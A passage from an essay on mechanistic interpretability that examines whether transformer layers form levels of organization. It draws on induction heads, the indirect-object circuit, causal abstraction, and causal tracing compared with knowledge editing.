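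The pentagon also shows why neurons are often poor units of analysis. Suppose the two coordinates of the plane are two neurons, and feature 1 points along the first. The first neuron's values for features 1 to 5 are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all five, and every feature except the first needs both neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons and attention heads in real networks also often don't correspond neatly to a function. Unlike a tissue, which a biologist can divide into cells, a layer usually can't be divided into neurons without splitting up its features.

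### Feature splitting

Dictionaries don't provide a definite list of parts either, because the features in a dictionary depend on its size, which the researcher chooses. A larger dictionary often replaces one general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features also tended to be less general in larger CLTs.

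In a related problem, *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. The general feature can then end up representing "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Ameisen and colleagues call current dictionaries "flat" and think researchers probably need hierarchical ones, in which general and specific features can coexist.

Williams and colleagues question whether splitting is a problem. It would be a problem only if a network had a single correct decomposition, and they see no reason to assume that it does. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and molecules without treating any one of these as the true level. Similarly, the most useful decomposition of a network may depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or understand how it generalizes. This is a good argument about how fine the features should be, but it doesn't justify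 the krone shortcut, which predicts the wrong result when someone intervenes.

### Features of different grain in one layer

Suppose that layer 10 represents both "New York" and "a U.S. city". Being in layer 10 implies only that the two features share a position in the order of processing. It doesn't settle Craver's question of what puts two items at the same level. The features differ in generality, so no single degree of generality describes the layer. This difference also doesn't make one feature a component of the other, since New York is a U.S. city, not a part of one.

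None of this shows that depth and abstraction are unrelated. Superposition concerns how many features fit into a space and how much they overlap. The pentagon's five directions could represent five single words or five broad topics, and the angles between them would be the same. A layer could contain thousands of overlapping features, from specific to abstract, and the proportion of abstract ones could still rise with depth.

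There is some evidence of such a rise even within a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output, and traced which earlier features contributed to the new ones. One new feature responded to words that indicate uniqueness, and its inputs were features for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional". They say they often saw this pattern, though they didn't measure how often.

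Across whole models, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for specific input tokens were common in early layers, more abstract features in the middle, and features that promote specific output tokens in late layers. Lad and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in abstraction with other methods.

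## Where parts and wholes are found in a transformer

A transformer contains wholes made of working parts, even though its layers aren't parts of one another. Many of these wholes are circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task, and a circuit can span several layers. One of the best understood is the pair of attention heads, described earlier, that continues a repeated sequence such as a name.

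### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a text reads "tea plum desk frog plum". The model should predict "desk" next. As in the "Anna Kowalski" example, the earlier head records at each token which token came before it, so the record at "desk" is "follows plum". According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), this head finds the right token by matching positions, whatever the tokens are.

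At the second "plum", the later head's query matches the record "follows plum", which only "desk" has. If this match has a score of 6 and every other position has a score of 0, the softmax gives "desk" a weight of $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or about 0.99.

| Position | Token | Record from the earlier head | Weight in the later head at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea | none | 0.002 |
| 2 | plum | follows tea | 0.002 |
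| 3 | desk | follows plum | 0.990 |
| 4 | frog | follows desk | 0.002 |
| 5 | plum | follows frog | 0.002 |

The later head then copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the score of "desk" as the next token.

The circuit works for any tokens, so it doesn't need to store the fact that "desk" follows "plum". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) use this property to identify induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They repeat a sequence of random tokens, then check that during the repeat a head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time, and that the head's output raises that token's score.

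In Craver's terms, the whole is the activity of continuing the sequence, and the activities of the two heads are its components. The later head matches records that the earlier head supplies, and those records affect the prediction in this way only through the later head. Neither head is a part of the other, so the later head is not at a higher level.

The usual terminology makes it easy to confuse the part with the whole. Olsson and colleagues use "induction head" only for the later head, while Beckmann and Queloz also use it for the whole circuit. When the later head and the circuit share a name, readers may credit the head's layer with the whole circuit's capacity and then call that layer higher.

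### The parts of a head

Each head also has parts. Elhage and colleagues combine its query and key weights into a query-key map, which determines where the head attends, and its value and output weights into an output-value map, which determines what it writes. In the later head, the query-key map links the token "plum" with the record "follows plum", and the output-value map turns the identity of "desk" into a higher score for "desk". With a different output-value map, the head would still attend to the right position but write something else. Both maps contribute to what the head does, so they are one level below it, even though they are in the same layer.

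The maps consist of learned weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices of an induction head. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training could change the weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace. In their experiments, 3 of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of the head. This suggests that the useful parts at this level are patterns across many weights rather than single weights.

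### The circuit as part of a larger capacity

The copying circuit can itself be a component of a higher-level whole. Language models usually predict late tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it as the model's loss (its penalty for poor predictions) on the 500th token minus its average loss on the 50th.

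Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads account for most of this improvement. In models with more than one layer, the heads formed in the same short period of training when in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the sharp improvement shifted too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational, and the researchers say that other factors could explain it.

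*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some causal evidence from slightly larger models. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but remained above chance, so other components must also have contributed. Switching off an equal number of other heads had little or no effect. These results show that induction heads matter for this task, but not that they account for most in-context learning in general.

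### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues (2022) found a larger circuit in GPT-2 Small, which identifies the indirect object of a sentence. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced it in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. In one example, Matthew and Robert have fun at school, and then Robert gives a ring to someone. The model should continue with "Matthew".

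The circuit does this in three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "Robert" appears twice.
2. Inhibition heads write a signal about the repeated name to the stream.
3. Mover heads, which copy whatever name they attend to, use this signal to avoid "Robert". They attend mainly to "Matthew" and raise its score.

Merullo and colleagues found these components by *path patching*, a form of activation patching that works backwards from the answer. They first looked for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They patched only the paths between attention heads and let the model recompute its MLPs, so the method doesn't identify MLPs as separate parts and the circuit is an incomplete list of components.

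It still has a clear nested structure. Naming Matthew is the activity of the whole. Copying the remaining name is one component of that activity, and what a single mover head does is a component of the copying. The mover heads are in several layers, including 15, 16 and 18, but they all contribute to the same step, and none is a component of another.

GPT-2 Medium also has a *negative* mover head in layer 19, which attends to the second "Robert" and lowers its score. Of all the heads, this one had the largest effect on the difference between the two names' scores. But it contributes to the answer separately from the mover heads in earlier layers and doesn't contain them, so it is not at a higher level than they are.

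### Mapping an algorithm to components

"Find the repeated name, then give the other one" is a simple algorithm with one intermediate variable, the repeated name. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a network carries out an algorithm like this. The researcher first maps each variable to a set of components, which may be in several layers. For example, the repeated name might map to all the heads that detect it.

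The test uses two prompts with the same names. In the base prompt, Robert gives the ring, so the answer is "Matthew". In the source prompt, Matthew gives it, so the answer is "Robert". If we run the algorithm on the base prompt but set its variable to "Matthew", its value in the source prompt, it will answer "Robert". We then run the network on the base prompt and replace the activations of the mapped components with those from the source run. If the mapping is correct, the network should also answer "Robert".

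For a base prompt $b$, a source prompt $s$, a variable $V$ and its set of components $C$, the condition is

$$\text{Algorithm}(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s)) = \text{Network}(b;\ C \leftarrow C(s))$$

In the strict version, this has to hold for every pair of prompts. One pair is weak evidence, because different algorithms can make the same prediction. Suppose a rival algorithm stores the name that appears only once and outputs it. It also predicts a switch to "Robert". The two algorithms make different predictions if the source prompt has different names, say Anna and Tom, with Tom repeated. The rival algorithm would output "Anna", while the original one would provide no basis for choosing between "Matthew" and "Robert".

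The variable is "high-level" in the sense that it leaves out detail. The variable and its set of components are two descriptions of the same stretch of computation, so this is a case of coarse-graining. Each head in the set is a part of that stretch, but the algorithm's other variables are not parts of this variable. The variable also doesn't belong to a later layer than its components, and if they are in layers 6 and 9, it has no single layer.

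### Components that belong to several circuits

Many heads contribute to more than one circuit. Merullo and colleagues compared the circuit for indirect objects with the one that GPT-2 Medium uses for the Colored Objects task. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the pencil's colour.

| Step | Indirect objects | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
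| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Largely the same heads, including ones in layers 6 and 9 |
| Guide the copying | Three inhibition heads, which signal what to avoid | Three content gatherer heads in layers 11 and 12, which signal what to look for |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads and one negative mover head | Mostly the same mover heads |

Among the most important 2 percent of heads, 25 of 32 (78 percent) were in both circuits. But circuits for different tasks don't always overlap. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with the one for indirect objects. The two tasks that Merullo and colleagues compared also have a relevant similarity, since both end by copying a word from the prompt.

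*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly notes that all its tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads they shared might have helped to produce the answer rather than to weigh the evidence. It also reviews a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, in which the circuit for identifying indirect objects persisted but gained connections when they varied the prompts. It concludes that researchers should not assume that a circuit will, or won't, carry over to a new setting.

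The inhibition heads are also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Replacing their activations slightly improved the result. GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6 percent of the Colored Objects questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit work more like the one for indirect objects, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

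Craver requires a component to contribute to what the whole does. By this standard, the inhibition heads are components of the model's success at naming indirect objects but not at naming colours, although they are active during both tasks. Their place in a hierarchy therefore depends on the task, even though their depth stays the same.

The number of steps between a part and a whole can also vary. In the repeated sequence, the later induction head is a direct component of the copying capacity, so it is one step below the whole. In the circuit for indirect objects, an induction head helps detect the repeated name, and this detection is a component of the task, so the head is two steps below the whole.

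### Whether nested parts form levels

Philosophers disagree about what cases like this show. Craver would answer that a level is always relative to a particular whole, so a head has a level only relative to the activities it contributes to. A head can be one step below one activity and two steps below another without contradiction, just as a street can be the first turning on one route and the second on another.

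Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, objects that this leaves very little of the idea of a level. Being at different levels should contrast with being at the same level, and he argues that Craver's account gives no good criterion for when two things are at the same level. The weak criterion puts any two components of a mechanism at the same level unless one contains the other, which has the odd results already described for layers and heads. Eronen therefore considers a stronger criterion, which puts two things at the same level only if both are *direct* components of the same mechanism, meaning that neither is part of any other component.

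The stronger criterion also has a problem. It places the two heads that continue a repeated sequence at the same level, but not their query-key maps, because the maps belong to different heads. Yet the maps are the same kind of thing and do the same kind of job.

An earlier paper, *No Levels, No Problems* (Eronen, 2013), shows that this conflicts with Craver and Bechtel's claim that causes and effects are always at the same level. When a rod cell in the eye signals to another cell, glutamate molecules from vesicles in the rod bind to sites on the other cell's receptors. The molecules and the binding sites interact, but they are not at the same level because they are parts of different components.

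The induction circuit has the same structure. The earlier head's output-value map writes the record "follows plum", and the later head's query-key map reads it. These two maps interact, but they are not at the same level under the stronger criterion.

Craver and Bechtel could reply with a narrower claim, that a whole and its own part never cause changes in each other. Their main arguments support only this claim, since they rely on wholes and parts overlapping. The narrower claim is also enough for the earlier argument about layers. If layer 20 contained layer 10, then layer 10's influence on layer 20 would be a part causing a change in its whole, which the claim rules out.

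Eronen proposes replacing levels with two ideas, composition and scale. Composition concerns what is part of what. A scale orders things by a measurable property, such as size or speed, whether or not one is part of another. Composition and scale often group things differently. For example, the direct components of the light-detecting mechanism in a rod cell include both sodium ions and the cell's outer segment, which differ in size by a factor of at least ten million.

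The same is true in GPT-2 Medium, though the difference is smaller. An MLP has about 8.4 million weights, 32 times as many as an attention head's roughly 260,000, yet both can be direct components of the same behaviour. Depth also fits into Eronen's proposal as a scale, because a layer's number is a measurable property, and a difference in depth doesn't imply that one thing is part of another.

Eronen also doubts that neuroscientists rely on levels of mechanism. The phrase "cellular level" appeared in fewer than 3.5 percent of articles in *The Journal of Neuroscience* over ten years. When neuroscientists use the word "level", he says, they usually mean levels of processing. Interpretability researchers who call late layers "higher" are therefore following a common usage, but it does not imply that later layers are made up of earlier ones.

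Potochnik argues in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* that the concept of levels may mislead more than it helps. Levels should let us compare different things, but composition provides only what she calls nests, in which each whole contains its own parts. A sodium ion can be part of an elephant or of a simple salt solution. If its level depended on what it was part of, it could change level just by moving from one to the other.

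This fits the reused heads well. The nest for naming indirect objects and the nest for naming colours share 25 heads, but the heads do not all belong to a common set of levels. Potochnik accepts that studying parts and wholes is often useful, but argues that researchers can do it without levels. She suggests networks as one alternative to explore, and admits that her scepticism makes her an outlier.

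Wimsatt takes a position between these views. Eronen and Potochnik both report that he regards levels as a real and important feature of nature, but not one that appears everywhere. He uses the term *causal thickets* for systems whose parts and wholes are no longer neatly related. A single circuit in a transformer is quite orderly, since we can list its steps and the heads in each. The whole network looks more like a thicket, because the same heads work in several circuits and some are active without contributing. Beckmann and Queloz add that one head can perform several functions at once.

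Everyone in this debate accepts that things have parts, but they disagree about whether the word "level" adds anything. In a transformer, it seems to add little. "This head is a component of the step that detects the repeated name" already identifies the part and the whole. "This head is at a lower level" is true in Craver's sense, but only once we specify the whole, and it can lead readers to compare the head's level with those of heads in other circuits, which his account doesn't support.

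### The search for one true decomposition

Interpretability researchers sometimes describe their goal as finding a network's "true" features or carving it "at its joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, but they still defend levels of mechanism. A researcher can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger mechanism, or study the ion channels that produce the firing. Both are mechanistic explanations, and neither is more real than the other.

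One researcher might explain the answer "Matthew" by the circuit's three steps, and another might explain how one mover head's maps copy a name. These explanations are compatible because the second fills in a detail of the first. Williams and colleagues see a similar idea in causal abstraction, a recent development that allows high-level and low-level descriptions of a network to serve different purposes.

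Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Grouping the mover heads from several layers passes this test because it lets researchers predict what happens when they change the inhibition signal. Dividing the network into single layers can also be useful, for example when engineers want to remove some layers.

### Three tiers that are not layers

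Beckmann and Queloz propose a hierarchy of three tiers of understanding. In the first, *conceptual understanding*, a model has a feature that brings together different descriptions of one thing. For example, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. In the second, *state-of-the-world understanding*, the model connects features to represent facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. In the third, *principled understanding*, the model has a circuit that captures a rule behind many facts.

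Their main example of the third tier is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network first memorized its training examples, and only after about 10,000 passes through them did it begin to do well on new ones. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation. One step is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19, so 55 and 71 are rotations of about 175 and 226 degrees. Together they make 401 degrees, which is one full turn and another 41 degrees, or 13 steps. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two angles, the network combines them with standard formulas such as

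$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

It does this at five rotation speeds at once, because a single speed would give neighbouring answers such as 12 and 14 almost the same score as 13.

This transformer has only one layer, so the highest tier of understanding can occur in a network with no later layers. The induction circuit needs two layers, but Beckmann and Queloz rank it below principled understanding because it applies a general procedure without capturing a principle that connects facts.

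The tiers are not levels of organization either. Beckmann and Queloz rank kinds of understanding by how much they unify, not by depth or by what is part of what. A fact connects features, so the second tier is loosely composed of things from the first, but the third tier doesn't consist of facts from the second. As the adding network trained further, a penalty on large weights removed the examples it had memorized, and its accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. Its circuit for addition worked without the memorized facts, whereas an organism could not survive without its cells.

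## Errors that follow from reading later layers as higher levels

Calling a later layer "higher" can lead to wrong conclusions about what explains its activity, what causes what, and where to intervene in a model, even though interpretability researchers rarely claim outright that a later layer consists of earlier ones. Researchers have studied one of these mistakes in detail, which is assuming that the best place to edit a fact is the place where they find it. Most of the others are risks with no clear published case.

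### Explaining a layer by earlier layers

Suppose a model reads "Rome is in", and the state after layer 20 contains a feature that favours "Italy". A researcher traces this feature to an attention head in layer 10 that copied information about Rome to the position of "in". If layer 10 were at a lower level than layer 20, tracing the feature to that head would look like a reduction in Oppenheim and Putnam's sense, similar to explaining what an organism does by what its cells do.

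Explaining layer 20 in terms of layer 10 gives a causal history, like explaining a fire by the match that started it. Reading later layers as higher levels leads people to mistake this for a reduction, like explaining a cell by its molecules. A cell contains nothing besides its molecules, so a complete account of the molecules and their arrangement leaves nothing out. Layer 20 and the nine layers between it and layer 10 each have their own weights, so someone who knew everything about layer 10 still couldn't predict what layer 20 would do with layer 10's output.

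Reduction is transitive, so if each layer reduced to the one before, the whole model would reduce to its embedding table, much as Oppenheim and Putnam proposed that all the sciences reduce to physics. But two models with the same embedding table could complete the same prompt differently.

This is only a risk, since no known paper presents such an explanation as a reduction. Researchers usually describe these explanations in causal terms. For example, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a model's internal states as a causal graph and ask which of them carry the effect of the prompt to the answer. In the Rome example, it is accurate to say that layer 10 supplied information that later layers used to compute the "Italy" feature. To find out what layer 20 contributes, a researcher has to examine that layer's heads and neurons.

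### Top-down causation and the loop in text generation

Treating early layers as the bottom level and late layers as the top makes every forward pass look like bottom-up causation. Craver and Bechtel would object that causes never cross levels. A simpler objection is that no layer is part of another, so the pass contains only ordinary causes and effects.

Text generation also seems to involve top-down causation, because the model takes each new token as input for the next pass. If a 32-layer model completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome", layer 1 processes "Rome" in the next pass, so the last layer has affected the first.

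This is still one event causing a later one. A person who writes a shopping list and reads it an hour later is affected by their own earlier decision in much the same way.

The route from later layers back to earlier ones also carries little information. Models usually store the keys and values that each attention head computed at earlier positions. When the model processes "Rome", a head in layer 10 can use the keys and values it computed for the earlier words from the states after layer 9. It can't use the states after layer 20. In a standard transformer, layer 20's earlier results can reach layer 10 only by affecting which token the model produces. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, while a state with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits.

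Even so, the loop can change what a model does. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill in some at each step, so the partly finished answer keeps returning as input. They edited facts in these models and optimized each edit with the answer still entirely blank. The edits worked when the new answer was one token long but got much worse for longer answers, because the model then received partly filled answers that the optimization had not covered. Including such answers in the optimization restored much of the performance. Park and Jo found the cause by following the order of the steps, without referring to levels.

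No known paper claims top-down causation between transformer layers in Craver and Bechtel's sense, so this error too is only a risk. The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" also have harmless uses. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses them for research strategies. A top-down study starts from a behaviour and looks for the components responsible, while a bottom-up study starts from the components.

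### Properties that "emerge" at a layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and find that accuracy jumps at some layer. The jump doesn't show that a new level of organization begins there, so saying that the property "emerges" at that layer can mislead.

Suppose the state after layer 11 has one direction for whether a sentence's subject is plural and another for whether its verb is plural. We train a linear probe to tell whether the two agree. If the four combinations are equally common, no linear probe can get more than three of them right, so its accuracy is at most 75 percent. Now suppose the MLP in layer 12 computes agreement and writes the result to the residual stream along a separate direction. The linear probe's accuracy rises to 100 percent. But a small neural network used as the probe could have reached 100 percent at layer 11 by combining the two directions itself,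 so the layer at which agreement "emerges" depends on the probe.

The change at layer 12 lets later components use agreement directly, but it isn't emergence in Wimsatt's sense, because layer 11 is not a part of layer 12. Describing the result as "a linear probe can read agreement from layer 12 onwards" avoids the confusion.

Decoding a property from a layer doesn't show that the model uses the property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies inferring use from decoding as a temptation in earlier probing research. It cites evidence that models can encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task they were trained on. It also describes a similar finding in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predict how people categorize the object.

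A rise in probe accuracy can still be a useful clue to where a model looks up a fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict which sport an athlete plays. They treated the layers where accuracy rose quickly as the ones that look up the fact, then tested this by retraining those layers.

### Where a fact is found and where to edit it

If facts belonged to particular levels, it would make sense to find a fact's level and change it there. Meng and colleagues' method for finding facts, *causal tracing*, seems to support this approach. They run the model three times:

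1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes the right answer less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but return one internal state to its value from the clean run.

The effect of that state is the amount of probability it recovers:

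$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that position, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

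Meng and colleagues then edited the MLP weights with a method called ROME. It treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they work out a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and change the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text and $\Lambda$ is a vector chosen so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The key for the Space Needle now returns the new value, and the formula disturbs other memories as little as possible. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one for practically every edited fact, and for 96.4 percent of paraphrases. The edits generalized best at layer 18, close to the peak that tracing had found. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had correctly identified where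 the model stores facts.

Their comparison averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing for each fact separately. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew, and tested whether an edit worked better at a layer where tracing found more information about that fact. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers.

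They also tested how much of the variation in editing success they could predict:

| What they used to predict editing success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| The choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Much of the variation behind the 94.7 percent figure probably comes from failures at the last layer tested, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every other layer. That leaves tracing little to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another dataset, and GPT-2 XL. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

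The residual stream makes the result easier to understand. Suppose layers 5 to 9 together add 10 units of a "Seattle" direction at the last token of "Space Needle". An edited MLP in layer 12 could subtract those 10 units and add 10 units of "Paris", even though layer 12 had no role in storing the original fact. The edit would work as long as layer 12 comes before the attention heads that copy "Seattle" to the end of the prompt. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, so the two papers disagree less than it may seem.

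Tracing was more useful for finding the right position in the text. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, and Park and Jo found that editing masked diffusion models also works best at that token. The best layers for editing overlapped with but did not exactly match those that tracing found, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring editing success directly.

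The original inference is still in use. *Moir* (2026), a knowledge-editing paper, uses causal tracing to justify its choice of layers to edit in each of six model versions. These may well be good layers, since editing often works across a wide range of layers, but tracing alone doesn't establish that. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) also starts from tracing, which pointed to layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but then compares eight candidate layer ranges on the same 1,000 facts.

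Skipping that comparison can be costly. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how often edits succeeded on WikiBio, one of five datasets they used:

| How they chose the layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| The best single layer for all facts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| The best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Datta and colleagues chose the best layers by trying them on the test data, which favors those two rows. WikiBio was also unusually difficult, and a single layer scored above 0.95 on most of the other datasets. But they found that a good layer chosen on one dataset usually worked well on another, so the advantage over tracing probably isn't just due to how they chose the layer.

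Location may still matter. The evidence on *unlearning*, which aims to remove knowledge from a model, is mixed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to work. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used models in which they had chosen where the knowledge was stored. They trained the models on the personal details of invented people, and training on each group's details could change only that group's assigned 5 percent of the weights. They measured how well each unlearning method's changes picked out the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method that they restricted to the right weights unsurprisingly scored 0.915. It also removed email addresses more durably, as its model leaked the fewest after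 further training on other people's data. For phone numbers and driver's licences, it was no more durable than the best existing method.

Boglioni and colleagues had picked these locations, which were individual weights, at random from almost every layer, so the benefit of finding them is no reason to look for the right layer. Knowledge that a model learns in ordinary training may also be more spread out.

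Guo and colleagues found that knowing what a component does helps researchers edit a model's facts. They compared retraining only the MLPs that look up a fact with retraining components that tracing had identified by their effect on the output. Retraining the lookup MLPs made the old answer harder to recover through multiple-choice questions or further training. Retraining the components found by tracing was often no better than retraining the whole model. This fits the suggestion by Vilas and colleagues that editing may have gone wrong in the earlier result because researchers had located a component without working out, step by step, what it does.

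### Choosing a layer to read or steer

The last layers are a doubtful choice for detecting an abstract concept, such as whether an answer is correct, because their representations become more specific to particular tokens again. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, for example, the layer that best separated good answers from bad ones came well before the end. A researcher who reads later layers as higher levels might choose one of the last layers because the concept is "high-level".

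The most general content can also come early. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced three forms of the same rule in GPT-J: a formula, a description in words and a concrete instance. The formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and the instances in layers 13 to 15. Someone who expected the general rule to come after its instances would have looked in the wrong layers. The paper also uses these results to decide where to edit the rule, but tracing results don't show which layers to edit.

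*Steering* means adding a vector to the residual stream to change what a model writes, for example to make it more formal. Here the problem with the last layer follows from the unembedding. If we add a steering vector $v$ to the final vector $x$, after the last normalization, the score of token $t$ becomes

$$u_t \cdot (x + v) = u_t \cdot x + u_t \cdot v$$

The second term doesn't depend on the text, so steering at this point raises and lowers the scores of the same words by the same amounts in every sentence. If we add the vector in the middle of the network, later layers can combine it with the context and raise the scores of different formal words in a letter than in a legal contract.

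This argument rules out only the end of the network. Researchers have to measure which earlier layer is best, and the best layer for reading a concept may not be the best for steering it, just as the best layer for finding a fact may not be the best for editing it. A layer number that works in one model also may not work in another. Datta and colleagues found that the best layer for editing depends on the model, and *Moir* reports that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, moved the tracing peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14.

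Choosing a late layer only because a concept is abstract is risky, though no published result is known to have failed for that reason. If layer 20 gives the best result, it is safer to claim only that it did so among the layers compared, for this concept and model.

### Matching layers to brain areas

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same images or sentences. They then fit a linear map from each layer's activations to the activity recorded in each brain area, and see which layer predicts each area best. In image networks, the best layer is often later for areas further along the visual pathway. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network and the brain have the same levels of organization.

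At most, the match connects two levels of processing. A similarity between the two orders can't provide the part–whole relation that both lack.

The order of layers is also hard to match exactly to the order of brain areas. Many different orderings of the macaque's visual areas fit the anatomy equally well, and models with different numbers of layers tend to do similar work at the same relative depth, so a given layer number could not correspond to the same brain area in all models. The best layer may also predict an area only slightly better than other layers do. If layer 12 predicts an area with a correlation of 0.41, and the other layers from 9 to 15 all reach 0.40, it would be misleading to report only "layer 12".

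Two systems can also match for a simpler reason than shared computations. Later layers of a language model have usually combined information from more of the text, so a brain area that responds to longer stretches of speech could match them best for that reason alone.

Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the outside world, because the model may use different computations from those that produced its training data. The same caution applies to brains. A match between a layer and a brain area supports a claim such as "among the layers of this model, layer 12 best predicts this area". Showing that the area computes the same thing as the layer requires separate evidence, such as an experiment that interferes with the area. The stronger conclusion about levels is a risk here, not a documented error.

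### Late layers as a high-level explanation

A psychologist can study memory without knowing any quantum physics. If we treat late layers as the "high level" of a transformer, we might wrongly conclude that we can likewise explain a model's behaviour by its late features without studying the mechanism.

Reading later layers as higher levels confuses depth with Marr's levels of analysis. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend Marr's levels to interpretability researchers and explain them with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it adds the last digits first and carries when the sum is too large. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or silicon. The display is the last part of the register to change, but describing it is still describing the implementation, whereas "it adds" describes the whole machine. Similarly, a description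 of layer 30's activations is no closer to Marr's computational level than a description of layer 2's. Vilas and colleagues also warn against equating levels of abstraction with levels of physical organization or with Marr's levels of explanation.

A description of late layers can also miss what a high-level explanation should capture. Two models could both have an "Italy" feature in layer 30 when they read "Rome is in", even though one looks up the country of any city and the other has memorized a few common phrases. Layer 30 looks the same in both, but they may complete "Bergamo is in" differently. The high-level explanation of the first model is that it looks up the city's country, and to check this we have to examine the steps before layer 30 or test other cities.

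No known paper makes exactly this mistake, but He and colleagues make a claim that could encourage it. They write that emergence means "lower-level descriptions say little about neural network behaviors". One of their examples is a flock of birds, where each bird follows rules such as steering towards the average heading of its neighbours. They argue that nobody could find this rule by studying a single bird. That is true of a bird on its own, but the explanation of flocking still depends on the individual birds and how they interact. They don't apply their claim to late layers, and they also hold that a full understanding needs all three of Marr's levels.

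High-level explanations can legitimately leave out a lot, as the simple algorithms in causal abstraction do. But researchers still have to test such an algorithm by intervening on the network's components, whichever layers they are in.

### "Higher-level" as shorthand

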